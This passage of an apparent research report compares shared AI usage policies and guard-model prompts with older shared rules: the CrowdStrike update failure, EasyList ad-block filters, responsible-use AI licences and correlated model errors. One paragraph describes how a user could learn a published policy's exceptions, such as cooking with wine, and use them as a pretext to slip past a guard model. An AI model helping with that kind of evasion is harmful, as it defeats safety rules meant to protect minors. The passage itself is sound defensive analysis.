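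Subscribers can't always get corrections as quickly as they get mistakes, because a mistake can disable the system that delivers corrections, as happened here. An AI policy file is unlikely to crash an operating system, but a rule that blocked all of an agent's network access could stop it from fetching the next version. Adopters can avoid this by exempting the software that loads policies from the policies' control and by keeping the last version that worked.

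The validator compared the rule with a description of the program, not with the program itself. A schema check on an AI policy would have the same kind of flaw. Under Microsoft's draft specification for agent policies, a missing field would have silently disabled the rule instead of causing a crash. In both cases, the adopter would find the problem by running the new file on a real system with a case that the rule should catch.

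Before the failure, customers could keep the Falcon program one or two versions behind the latest release, and many did so as a precaution. The setting didn't apply to the rules, so these customers received the faulty rules at the same time as everyone else. Similarly, an organization that tests every new version of its guard model could still load a faulty policy if it loads policy updates automatically.

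CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, and its program now checks that a value exists before reading it. The company also now releases new rules in stages, running them first on its own computers, then sending them to a small group of customers, and extending them to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can choose when and where they receive rule updates. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the other 8.4 million could have been spared.

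Staged release works best for catching mistakes that show up quickly. A crash is obvious within minutes. If a new prompt made a guard model refuse 3% of harmless questions, the first group might not notice unless the maintainer compared refusal rates before and after the change. A prompt that let more harmful answers through would be even harder to detect, and would need test cases at each stage.

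Delay can make threat intelligence useless, because many malicious files and domains are active for only a day. A company that spends 24 hours testing an indicator may share it after the attack is over. Most AI usage rules are much less urgent. A new jailbreak may need a response within hours, but a revised rule on alcohol or refunds can usually wait a week while a few deployers try it.

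## Ad-blocking filter lists and the publishers who read them

Unlike paid threat intelligence, EasyList, the most popular list of rules for blocking online ads, is public. Volunteers have maintained it since 2005, and advertisers can read each new rule as soon as it appears. Its edit history is also public, so researchers can measure how long mistakes lasted and how advertisers reacted.

### How a rule reaches the browser

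An ad blocker checks each file that a web page requests against a list of rules. Brave (2020), a company whose browser uses EasyList, illustrates the format with these two:

```
||example.org/ad
@@||example.org/advice
```

The first rule blocks every address at example.org that begins with `/ad`. It blocks a banner stored under `/ads/`, but it would also block a page of advice. The second rule begins with `@@`, which marks an exception, so the browser loads the advice page. A page at `/adventure` would stay blocked until someone noticed the mistake. Other rules hide parts of a page, such as the empty frame around a blocked ad.

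Anyone can report a problem with EasyList on a forum, on the code-sharing site GitHub or by email, but only a few people can change the list, which currently has four maintainers. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that the five most active contributors made 77% of the changes over nine years, with a median gap of about an hour between changes.

Many ad blockers load EasyList by default, so users usually subscribe to it without knowing. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 173 million devices used the list in January 2019. The popular extension Adblock Plus used to fetch a new copy every four days and later switched to daily updates. Chrome extensions can also include the rules in the extension itself. Google's *Skip review for eligible changes* explains that an update needs no review, and usually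 goes live within minutes, if it only changes rules in ways Google considers safe.

Subscribers also depend on the maintainer's server. AdGuard's *EasyList is in trouble and so are many ad blockers* describes how a few Android browsers with a programming flaw downloaded the list every time they started. Traffic rose to 10 or 20 times normal, the volunteers' hosting service throttled the file, and many ad blockers could not get updates until the service resolved the overload. AdGuard's users were unaffected because the company keeps copies of the lists on its own servers. A large adopter of a shared AI policy could also host its own copy.

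### Who found the mistakes, and how long they lasted

Alrizah and colleagues compared EasyList's edits from November 2009 to December 2018 with the reports on its forum. They matched 5,284 reports to the edits that fixed them. Of these reports, 1,584 (30%) concerned false positives, and the rest concerned ads that the list missed. False positives made up 23% of all error topics on the forum.

| Who reported the problem | Wrongly blocked content | Missed ads |
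|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users | 530 (33%) | 853 (23%) |
| New forum members | 371 (23%) | 307 (8%) |
| Experienced forum members | 415 (26%) | 1,500 (41%) |
| Developers of ad blockers | 83 (5%) | 99 (3%) |
| Editors of EasyList and other lists | 185 (12%) | 941 (25%) |

Anonymous users and newcomers reported more than half of the false positives but less than a third of the missed ads. Some of these users were probably website owners. The researchers expected owners to prefer the forum because editors reply there.

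To find out how long the false positives had lasted, Alrizah and colleagues loaded old web pages from the Internet Archive with the version of EasyList in use at the time. They reproduced 570 errors. More than half had existed for over a month before anyone reported them, and fewer than a quarter had lasted less than four days. The longest-lasting errors were on websites with too few visitors to appear in traffic rankings.

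Editors corrected errors quickly once someone reported them. The paper gives an average of 2.09 days between report and correction, but this counts seven groups of reporters equally. Weighting each group by its number of reports gives about 2.5 days. Errors therefore went unnoticed for most of their lifetime, and the data do not include errors that nobody reported.

In two-thirds of the cases, a new rule blocked harmless content that was already on the site. In the rest, a web designer gave harmless content a name that EasyList already blocked. Editors had added more than half of the faulty rules to catch missed ads, so fixing missed ads often caused harmless content to be blocked. About a tenth of the faulty rules came from other lists when EasyList merged with them, so errors spread from one list to another.

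Digiday's *'Just four dudes'* describes an EasyList rule that hid dealers' listings from some visitors to the car marketplace Autotrader UK. The visitors complained, and staff eventually traced the fault to the rule. Avoiding it would have meant changing hundreds of thousands of pages, so the company asked for an exception. One EasyList maintainer preferred that Autotrader change its own code, and the dispute took nearly a week to settle. Digiday notes that the maintainers fix many problems within hours.

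Autotrader could at least find the rule. When a shop's chatbot refuses a parent's question, the parent can't tell whether the cause is a shared policy, a local override or the model itself, and the shop may not know either. AI deployers would need to attach a rule number to each refusal and tell users where to report mistakes. Otherwise, false positives in a shared AI policy could easily last longer than EasyList's, even if the policy is public.

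Mistakes in EasyList also reach people who never installed an ad blocker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting web trackers, finds that researchers most often use EasyList and its sister list EasyPrivacy as the correct answers when they build and test detectors. Some studies define a tracker as whatever is listed, so they count any tracker the volunteers missed as harmless. Training a guard model on verdicts from a shared AI policy would likewise carry the policy's gaps into the model.

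### Rules that match nothing

By Snyder and colleagues' count, EasyList's editors added 124,615 rules over nine years and removed 52,146. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. To see how many rules still had any effect, the researchers visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were the world's most popular sites, and the rest were a random selection of less popular ones. The researchers checked every request against that day's EasyList, leaving out the rules that only hide parts of a page.

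In the study, 90.16% of the blocking and exception rules never matched a request. The most useful rules tended to be old and general. One from 2010, which blocks certain files in any folder called `ads` on a .com site, matched 748,330 times. Rules that editors added during the study were about as likely as older ones to match a request, but those that did match were used only about a tenth as often.

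Some of the unused rules were still useful. Many rules apply to one website and would have counted as unused if that site wasn't among the 10,000. The researchers' software also didn't log in to sites or use them as a person would. The figure therefore describes ordinary browsing, and nobody seems to have updated it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, still puts the share of unused rules at roughly 90%.

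Unused rules barely slowed desktop computers, where checking a typical request took less than a millisecond. They caused longer delays on phones. An iPhone X took 0.24 seconds to prepare a list of 1,000 rules and 7.4 seconds for 40,000, and it had to repeat this whenever the rules changed. Apple also limited each list to 50,000 rules. EasyList used most of them, leaving little room for the regional lists that people need for websites in other languages.

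When Snyder and colleagues deleted the unused rules, the ad blocker blocked slightly more requests than before, which they attribute to the loss of exceptions. They got better results by checking the commonly used rules first and the others in the background. This cut the delay by 62.5% and kept over 99% of the blocking.

Exceptions also accumulate in shared rules for detecting cyberattacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that maintainers of these rules add 5.4 exclusions for every one they withdraw. The organizations that load the rules almost never read the changes. Exclusions were just as likely to persist when they weakened the only rule covering a particular kind of attack.

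Long prompts make guard models less reliable, so unused rules in an AI policy would reduce accuracy as well as slow the model down, which makes pruning more urgent. But a maintainer shouldn't prune by frequency alone because, as Snyder and colleagues acknowledge, a rarely used rule may block something especially harmful. A rule against helping someone build a bomb might match nothing for years and still be the most important one in the file.

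### How advertisers and publishers responded

EasyList's maintainers complain of ad companies that monitor each change to the list and then switch to new domains or scripts to get around it. Alrizah and colleagues found that editors had added 8,541 domains belonging to one ad network, PopAds, and removed only 38. Seven networks accounted for about a fifth of the ad-server domains on the list.

Many of these domains were disposable. Of the roughly 6,900 that the researchers tracked, 52% had no traffic three days after EasyList listed them, but most of those had been in use only briefly before the listing. The volunteers used programs to monitor certain websites for new domains and could often list one on the day it appeared. In a separate test of 1,400 domains, listing had a statistically significant effect on traffic for only 61%.

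Publishers often left relabeling blocked ads to an ad network. The researchers identified 311 websites that had relabeled their ads after EasyList blocked them, and 88% of these sites were clients of a single network, Yavli. EasyList's editors took 10.3 days on average to catch up with such changes.

Most advertisers reacted much less. Snyder and colleagues recorded nearly 2,000 cases in which a blocked file appeared at an address that no rule covered. One site, for instance, moved an image from a folder called `ad` to one called `gen`. But across all the files that new rules affected, they found no statistically significant reaction. This may be partly because changing an address breaks pages that still point to the old one and stops browsers from reusing stored copies.

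*Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (Drazner, Jonker and colleagues, 2019) followed the 5,000 most popular websites for 120 days in 2017 and checked whether each rule still matched on the sites where it had worked. EasyList's rules lost about 0.13% of their effectiveness per day, or roughly 10% over 75 days, before the decline levelled off. Ordinary redesigns could explain some of this. The study also tested Nano Defender, a less popular list aimed at scripts that detect ad blockers, and found no decline, although it had little data beyond the first 45 days.

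Chen, Snyder and colleagues (2020) made the largest of these measurements in *Improving Web Content Blocking With Event-Loop-Turn Granularity JavaScript Signatures*. To identify scripts by what they do instead of where they come from, they recorded the behaviour of scripts that EasyList and EasyPrivacy blocked, then searched 87,941 websites for unblocked scripts that behaved identically. They found at least one on 12.48% of the sites. In about two-thirds of the instances, the same script had moved to a new address. Deliberate evasion accounts for only part of the 12.48%, because some sites may have moved scripts for speed or because of company policy, and 29% of the instances were different programs that shared some code.

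Many publishers still don't adapt to filter lists. *SST-Guard* (2026) examined a newer arrangement in which a website's own server collects visitors' data for Google Analytics, so the browser need not contact Google directly. The filter list EasyPrivacy blocked 93.5% of the 40,199 requests that the researchers detected. Its rules work only if a site keeps Google's standard addresses or labels. Anyone can learn this by reading the list, yet most of the detected traffic still used the standard ones.

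A company with enough at stake can keep adapting indefinitely. In December 2023, YouTube was changing its anti-ad-blocker script so often that volunteers ran a web page showing whether the ad blocker uBlock Origin had caught up with the latest version (Boing Boing, *Site tracks whether uBlock Origin currently bypasses YouTube's anti adblocking shenanigans*, 2023).

Some publishers and advertisers challenged ad blocking in German courts and lost, as *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. In the US, a copyright demand led EasyList to remove a rule. EasyList's maintainers explained in AdGuard's *Ad blocking is under attack* that refusing would have put the whole project at risk, and that they had since added far fewer rules against anti-adblock scripts. A public AI policy that names companies or products could attract similar demands, which volunteers would struggle to fight.

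### Would a secret list have worked better?

None of these studies compares EasyList with a secret list, so they measure how advertisers respond to being blocked more than to reading the rules. An advertiser can install an ad blocker to see whether its ads appear, but by reading the list it can find out sooner and see which part of the address to change. Nano Defender's rules were also public, yet websites apparently didn't respond to them. Advertisers may care more about how many people use a list than about whether they can read it.

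Publishing a filter list probably helps adversaries most by revealing its exceptions, which they would struggle to discover by trial and error. Alrizah and colleagues describe an exception from 2010 for a video site whose domain registration ended in 2016. Another website then used the domain to deliver ads, and the editors didn't notice until January 2017. A different exception, added in January 2014, let through a file called `adframe.js` at one site's address. A news publisher served ads from a domain that began with that site's name but belonged to somebody else, and the editors discovered the abuse in November 2016.

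Chen and colleagues attribute evasion to the fact that the volunteers want to block a behaviour but write rules that target an address. An address is easy to change, while changing the behaviour may mean changing the business. Policy-engine rules that identify a tool by name and the old crawler names in robots.txt files have the same weakness. A guard-model prompt targets the behaviour, so the 16-year-old from the supermarket example probably won't get past it by calling vodka something else.

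Someone trying to evade the policy can still learn its boundaries from the prompt. The sample policy lists cooking with wine as safe, so he could use cooking as a pretext, much as a publisher could take a file name from an EasyList exception. Removing the cooking exception would make the chatbot refuse ordinary cooks. A maintainer who publishes such a prompt should therefore test the exceptions most thoroughly, using requests written to look as if they qualify, and give each exception an expiry date, as Policy Cards do.

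AI deployers would also miss much of the help that EasyList gets from its users. People who install ad blockers want the rules to work, so they report ads that get through as well as pages that break. Missed ads made up 70% of the reports that Alrizah and colleagues could match to a correction. A teenager who gets an answer he shouldn't have is unlikely to report it. Publishing an AI policy would help users and deployers find rules that block too much, but maintainers would have to look for most of the evasion themselves.

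## Open-source and responsible-use licences

A licence sets out what a copyright owner lets other people do with a work, and on what conditions. Software developers have reused one another's licence texts for decades, mostly to their benefit. The main open-source licences have kept the same wording for years, whereas EasyList's volunteers often change their list several times a day. More recently, AI developers have put usage rules into licences, but people tend to drop those rules when they pass a model on.

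### What standard licences save

The best-known reusable licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The lawyer Kyle Mitchell recalls in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that the GPL became "general" when its authors turned licences for individual programs, such as the text editor Emacs, into one licence that could cover any program.

A standard licence text saves work. A developer who sees that a program uses the MIT licence knows she may build it into a commercial product if she keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. Her company's lawyers can study the MIT licence once and then accept every program that uses it. Standard texts also make it easier to combine programs, because someone has usually already worked out which licences conflict. There are also fewer licences to compare: a product with 50 components has 1,225 pairs of licences to check if each component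 has its own, but only three pairs if the components share three licences.

In the early 2000s, many developers worried that too many organizations were writing their own licences, a problem they called licence proliferation. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that decides which licences count as open source, describes three complaints in *OSI and License Proliferation*. Developers found it hard to choose a licence, some licences could not be combined, and users of a product with many licences struggled to understand what they were agreeing to.

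In its 2006 report, an OSI committee sorted the existing licences into three broad groups but did not rank them further, as Galli wrote at the time in *Open-Source Licenses Get Categorized, Not Ranked*. The *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* conceded that the OSI could not make anyone use or avoid a particular licence. Smith (2012) recalled in *license committee*, a message to an OSI mailing list, that few authors had withdrawn their licences as a result. He had the impression that fewer new ones were appearing, but he was not sure.

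Most developers chose a few popular licences despite having many to choose from. In January 2024, the Apache and MIT licences together covered 55.6% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A public library of AI policies might therefore not need to limit how many it accepts, as long as adopters can see which ones other organizations have reviewed and used.

### Naming a licence so that software can read it

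A project may state its licence in a separate file, in its documentation or at the top of each source file, and the wording can vary. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, gives each common licence a short identifier that software can look up. A developer adds one line to a file:

```
SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT
SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0-only WITH Classpath-exception-2.0
```

The first line is for a file under the MIT licence. The second is for a file under version 2 of the GPL with a standard exception that makes it easier to combine the code with other programs. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX License IDs* explains that developers can also join identifiers with AND or OR, and create their own for unlisted licences by starting them with `LicenseRef-`.

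SPDX publishes the full licence text for each identifier at a permanent address. *SPDX clears confusion around software licenses* describes its guidelines for checking a project's copy against the official text, and counts over 300 licences on the list when version 3.0 came out. By February 2026, spdx_expression's *SPDX License List Data* listed 727 identifiers, 32 of them deprecated. SPDX did not stop licences from proliferating, but it made a long list of them manageable for software.

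AI policies could use the same system. An app might declare `teen-safety-2.0 WITH symptom-description`, where both names point to fixed public texts. An auditor would then know which shared policy the app declares and which local override it adds. Several current formats do not require a version number for the rules. An identifier cannot show that the declaration is true, and software can determine what a licence requires only if people have already analysed it.

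### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Ordinary open-source licences do not restrict what people use the software for. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed licences that let developers release AI systems while forbidding uses they considered harmful. These became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The "Open" versions let anyone use, change and redistribute a model free of charge, provided the restrictions stay attached.

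BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, published OpenRAIL-M, a general version of its licence, in August 2022. The licence lists 13 forbidden uses, including giving medical advice, impersonating people without their consent, predicting that someone will commit a crime, and publishing machine-generated content without disclosing that a machine produced it.

Anyone who distributes the model must give recipients a copy of the licence and include its restrictions in their own agreement with them. This also applies to modified versions, access through a website, and new models trained on the original's output to imitate it. Distributors can otherwise choose different terms, so someone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) could release the result under a new licence that contains the 13 bans. The research group CompVis (2022) released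 the image generator Stable Diffusion under a closely related licence, with the same wording for the duty to pass on the restrictions.

That release helped spread the terms. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the licences of 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face. RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024. The researchers attribute the growth to a few prominent models and the many versions people derived from them. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

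McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and reduced them to 22. Almost all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differ on subjects such as medicine and weapons.

### Standard clauses or clauses for each model

Some of these differences have good reasons. One of the four developers that McDuff and colleagues interviewed worked on robots and wanted to forbid physical harm to people and property, which a licence for a text model might not mention. BigScience's ban on medical advice has no exceptions, so it appears to rule out even a tool that doctors supervise, but one clause that McDuff and colleagues compared permits medical use under professional oversight.

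But every variation reduces the benefit of a standard text. One interviewee said that developers would struggle "to know the difference between license A and B", and another lacked both the legal expertise and the resources to adapt a licence. Anyone who combines two models with different restrictions will probably have to follow the stricter set.

The researchers propose "standardized customization" through a licence generator. Every licence would contain the same basic bans, and developers could add others grouped by subject, such as health or privacy. This would also suit shared AI policies, because adopters could see which rules were common to everyone and which were local. But the proposal is based on only four interviews, and the researchers did not test whether people understand the generated licences better. Several of them also helped create RAIL licences.

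### How terms go missing

A model's licence matters only if the next user can find it. Datasets already had this problem in 2023. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences of 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. They read the original papers and repositories and compared what they found with the labels on three popular sites:

| Site | No licence given | Label too permissive |
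|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After searching the original sources, the researchers still could not find a licence for about 31% of the datasets. They think many labels were wrong because someone mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

The second column of figures overstates how often a site gave false permission, because it counts a missing label as more permissive than a ban on commercial use. In the paper's detailed results, the researchers classified 432 datasets as non-commercial or academic-only. Of these, Hugging Face labelled 122 (28%) as available for commercial use, GitHub 58 (13%) and Papers with Code 7 (2%). Some of these cases are debatable, because the researchers treated OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence.

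Licence terms are often lost again when developers build applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, selected 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python programs that load them. They used a licence compatibility table to compare each model's licence with that of the application. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) involved incompatible licences. In 84.9% of these, the model had a licence designed for AI, such as RAIL, and the application had a permissive one, such as MIT.

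The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the table used, falling to 3.2% with the European Union's table, which lacks rules for AI licences. The researchers' own table is better suited to AI, but a mismatch still doesn't prove that anyone broke a licence. Some of these applications may not include the model and instead have a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face. The application's own code can then be under MIT while the model keeps its restrictions. The study is stronger evidence that restrictions stop being visible than that a third of applications are illegal.

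Fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to change from restrictive ones to permissive ones or to copyleft ones, which require derived works to keep the same terms. This happened even when the original terms did not seem to allow it. For example, anyone who distributes a modified version of Google's Gemma models must pass on the original agreement.

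Model developers often name an open-source licence without meeting even its simplest conditions. MIT, Apache and BSD licences let people do almost anything with a work if they keep the licence text and notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the models labelled with one of these licences lacked the full text. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study had both the text and a copyright notice.

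The most recent audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Where every item had a licence, AI-specific terms were kept in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it did not carry its type of licence.

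Permissive licences appeared to be kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. However, about 91% of the application licences in the 2025 study were permissive, so an application would usually have matched a permissive dataset by chance. The high rate therefore doesn't show that developers were careful with these licences.

These figures cover popular models that declare their training data, and only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face do. The July audit also found that one-tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked. Clarifying the rights to a few datasets, such as ImageNet-1K, could therefore correct many chains, much as six corrections could have repaired thousands of P3P policies.

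### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose a laboratory releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on questions from a health forum, and a pharmacy chain uses the fine-tuned model to build a symptom checker.

| Step | What OpenRAIL-M requires | What happens | What the next person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory releases Alder | – | It attaches the licence with its 13 bans | "OpenRAIL-M" |
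| The hobbyist releases Alder-Health | Include the bans and a copy of the licence | He selects "Apache-2.0" from a menu and uploads only the model | "Apache-2.0" |
| The pharmacy releases its symptom checker | Do not give medical advice; bind users to the bans | It sees no bans, includes a copy of Alder-Health, and publishes the application under MIT | "MIT" |

The pharmacy's product does something the original licence forbids, even though the staff may have done what their lawyers asked. They searched for a model with an approved licence and ran a scanner, which found Apache and MIT licences and reported no conflict.

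If the laboratory notices, it can ask the hobbyist to correct his label, but the pharmacy and everyone else who already has a copy will still have the wrong label. The pharmacy could have found the problem by checking which model Alder-Health came from and reading that model's licence. Hugging Face has a field for naming the original model, but the hobbyist may have left it blank.

Usage policies could be lost in the same way if they were distributed as a label or an extra file with a model. The hobbyist could leave out a guard-model prompt as easily as a licence. An organization that deploys a model should therefore load its policy in its own application and check that it works, rather than assume that one came with the model.

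### Objections to use restrictions

One objection is that the restrictions are vague. Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him. He can't tell from OpenRAIL-M whether he, BigScience or the company could sue. The licence requires distributors to make the restrictions "enforceable", but doesn't specify by whom.

Company lawyers also have practical complaints. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that they may struggle to interpret the bans and match them to existing contracts, some of which they might have to change. BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, responded with a revised licence that lets distributors replace the responsible-use clause with a similar one that achieves the same purpose. This makes the terms easier to fit into a contract but harder for software to recognize,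 because every company can word them differently.

More fundamentally, these licences may be unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may not qualify for copyright. If they don't, the developer may have nothing to license. A contract could still bind people who accepted it, but not someone who received the model from a third party without agreeing to the contract. The pharmacy in the example could argue that it isn't bound for this reason.

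When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. People were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence appeared to forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney brought the case that Henderson and Lemley describe against websites offering such images.

Supporters reply that a licence can work without a lawsuit. Mitchell thinks the threat of being sued can deter people who have something to lose, provided they read the terms. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* presents licences as a complement to legislation and a way for developers to establish norms. This is plausible for a hospital or large company, but a norm can't influence developers who never see it, and the audits suggest that this is common.

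Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses are illegal. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licence terms. It requires developers of certain systems to bind licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

Other critics object to the word "open". The OSI's definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude particular uses, so OpenRAIL does not qualify. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that "open" refers to free access and flexible redistribution. In a debate summarized in the OSI's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some argued for another term, such as "responsible source". A company that accepts only OSI-approved licences will reject an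 OpenRAIL model, which may tempt people who fine-tune such models to label them as Apache-licensed.

### Courts interpret licences, but software executes policies

Licences are a limited guide to AI policies because a licence's text is fixed and a court can interpret it if people disagree, whereas a policy file takes effect as soon as the software loads it.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. Under the licence's ban on medical advice, the chatbot can still answer, and lawyers may argue later about whether the answer broke the ban. A judge could consider the ban's purpose and whether a pharmacist supervised the system. Under a policy file with the same ban, a guard model allows or blocks the answer within seconds. The guard model also interprets the rule, but nobody can present new evidence to it first. Vague wording that might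 never lead to a dispute under a licence can therefore produce false positives on the first day.

A policy file can also enforce a rule that a licence only states. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms prohibited such uses. A working guard model could have blocked those answers without a lawsuit.

Standard licences save legal work partly because their texts don't change. A lawyer who approved the MIT licence ten years ago doesn't need to review it again for each new program. An AI policy can also have a fixed, numbered text, so adopters could share a legal review of its wording. Each adopter would still have to test the policy on its own guard model.

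## The cases compared: uniformity, repeated errors and public rules

The older practices differ in what organizations share, who can read it and who fixes it, and these differences help explain how each failed.

| Practice | What organizations share | Route | Who can read it | Who corrects it | Worst recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | Short privacy statements | Copying | Anyone | Each website | An unreliable string spread to 13% of the sites studied |
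| AI rules in robots.txt | Names of crawlers | Mostly copying | Anyone | Each website or its host | Hundreds of sites named two retired crawlers and missed the active one |
| Email blocklists | Addresses of mail servers | Live lookup | Anyone, one address at a time | The list's operator | Closing lists made adopters reject all incoming mail |
| Social-network blocklists | Accounts and servers | Both | Usually anyone | The maintainer, sometimes after an appeal | A Twitter list cut off many trans and Black users who had done nothing wrong |
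| Hashes of extremist content | Fingerprints of files | Subscription | Members | Members | Unknown |
| Threat intelligence | Indicators and detection rules | Mostly subscription | The public, members or paying customers | The producer | A faulty CrowdStrike rule crashed 8.5 million computers |
| EasyList | Rules for blocking ads | Subscription | Anyone | Four maintainers | Over half of the 570 errors that researchers reproduced had lasted more than a month |
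| AI model licences | Restrictions on use | Copying | Anyone | Whoever republishes the model | AI-specific terms survived only 4.2% of steps from model to application |

The table has no row for AI policy files because nobody has yet recorded a serious failure of one, probably because the files are so new. The last column also makes closed systems look better than they should. Researchers found the P3P errors by scanning public files, but no outsider can scan the database of extremist content. The fastest failures came from subscriptions and live lookups, but EasyList's month-old errors show that a subscription doesn't guarantee a fast repair.

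### Ten chatbots and one mistaken refusal

Suppose a parent can ask ten shops' chatbots how to talk to a 15-year-old about drinking. The numbers below are illustrative. At first, each shop has its own rule, which wrongly refuses a given harmless request with probability 0.05, and the shops' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Expected refusals out of ten | Probability that all ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
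| Ten separate rules | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.05^10, about 1 in 10 trillion |
| One shared rule, equally accurate | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One shared rule, more accurate | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The more accurate rule, if each shop has a 0.3 chance of catching the error | 10 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.02 × 0.7^10, about 0.0006 |

If shops share a rule that is only as accurate as their separate rules, the average number of refusals stays the same, but the refusals are concentrated on a few requests that every shop refuses. A more accurate shared rule lowers the average, but every shop still refuses the same 2% of harmless requests.

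Whether the parent gains from sharing depends on how many chatbots she can try. If she asks only one, it refuses her 2% of the time under the better shared rule, instead of 5% under a separate rule. If she asks two, both refuse her only 0.25% of the time under separate rules, but still 2% of the time under the shared rule. Sharing therefore looks best where people have no real alternative, such as the assistant at their own bank or hospital, and worst where they would otherwise try several assistants.

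The result reverses for requests that a rule should block. If ten separate rules each let a harmful request through with probability 0.05, a teenager who tries all ten shops succeeds somewhere with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With one shared rule, his chance is 5%. This supports a common safety floor, since he needs only one careless shop. But he can reword his request, and under a shared rule a wording that works at one shop is likely to work at the others.

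The last row of the table is probably too hopeful. Thousands of websites pasted in P3P strings without changing them, and artists who could edit their robots.txt files mostly left them alone. If each shop had only a 0.05 chance of catching the error, the probability of refusal everywhere would be 1.2%. The shops' checks may also not be independent, because shops that rely on the test cases supplied with the rule will tend to miss the same mistakes. Finding an error also helps little if editing the policy doesn't change how the guard model behaves.

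### Separate systems with the same blind spots

The figure of 1 in 10 trillion holds only if separate rules lead to unrelated mistakes. Shops that write their own rules but run similar models probably make related mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even if the models came from different companies.

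Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may overstate the harm. Still, using different models gives applicants much less protection than the 0.3% figure suggests.

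Researchers dispute how much of this overlap reflects a shared flaw, since two models can fail on the same question simply because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two of the earlier datasets, allowing for the difficulty of each question. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question that every model gets wrong looks hard even if the cause is a shared flaw. When they examined only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, but the correlations grew as they added other companies' models for comparison.

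An estimate of homogenization depends on how much agreement the analyst expects and which systems are included. A parent refused by ten chatbots is no better off if the cause was a difficult question rather than a flaw in the shared policy's wording. The policy's maintainer needs to know which it was, because flawed wording should be edited, while a difficult question may need a human to answer it.

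Models vary in how they judge safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six models on about 350 prompts in six languages and found that they often reached contrasting judgements on the same input. The models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. Models can differ even when they apply the same policy. Majumdar and colleagues found that when Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 labelled Bluesky posts differently, they also relied on different parts of the policy, and the correlation between the rules they cited fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

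### Measuring homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the failures people actually share with those that would coincide by chance:

```
                  share of people whom every system fails
homogenization = ------------------------------------------------
                  product of the systems' separate failure rates
```

A result of 1 means joint failures are as common as chance predicts, and a higher number means the systems fail the same people more often than that. If two shops share a rule with a 5% error rate, the result is 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05), or 20. If they switch to a better rule with a 2% error rate, the result rises to 50, although the share of people failed by both shops drops from 5% to 2%.

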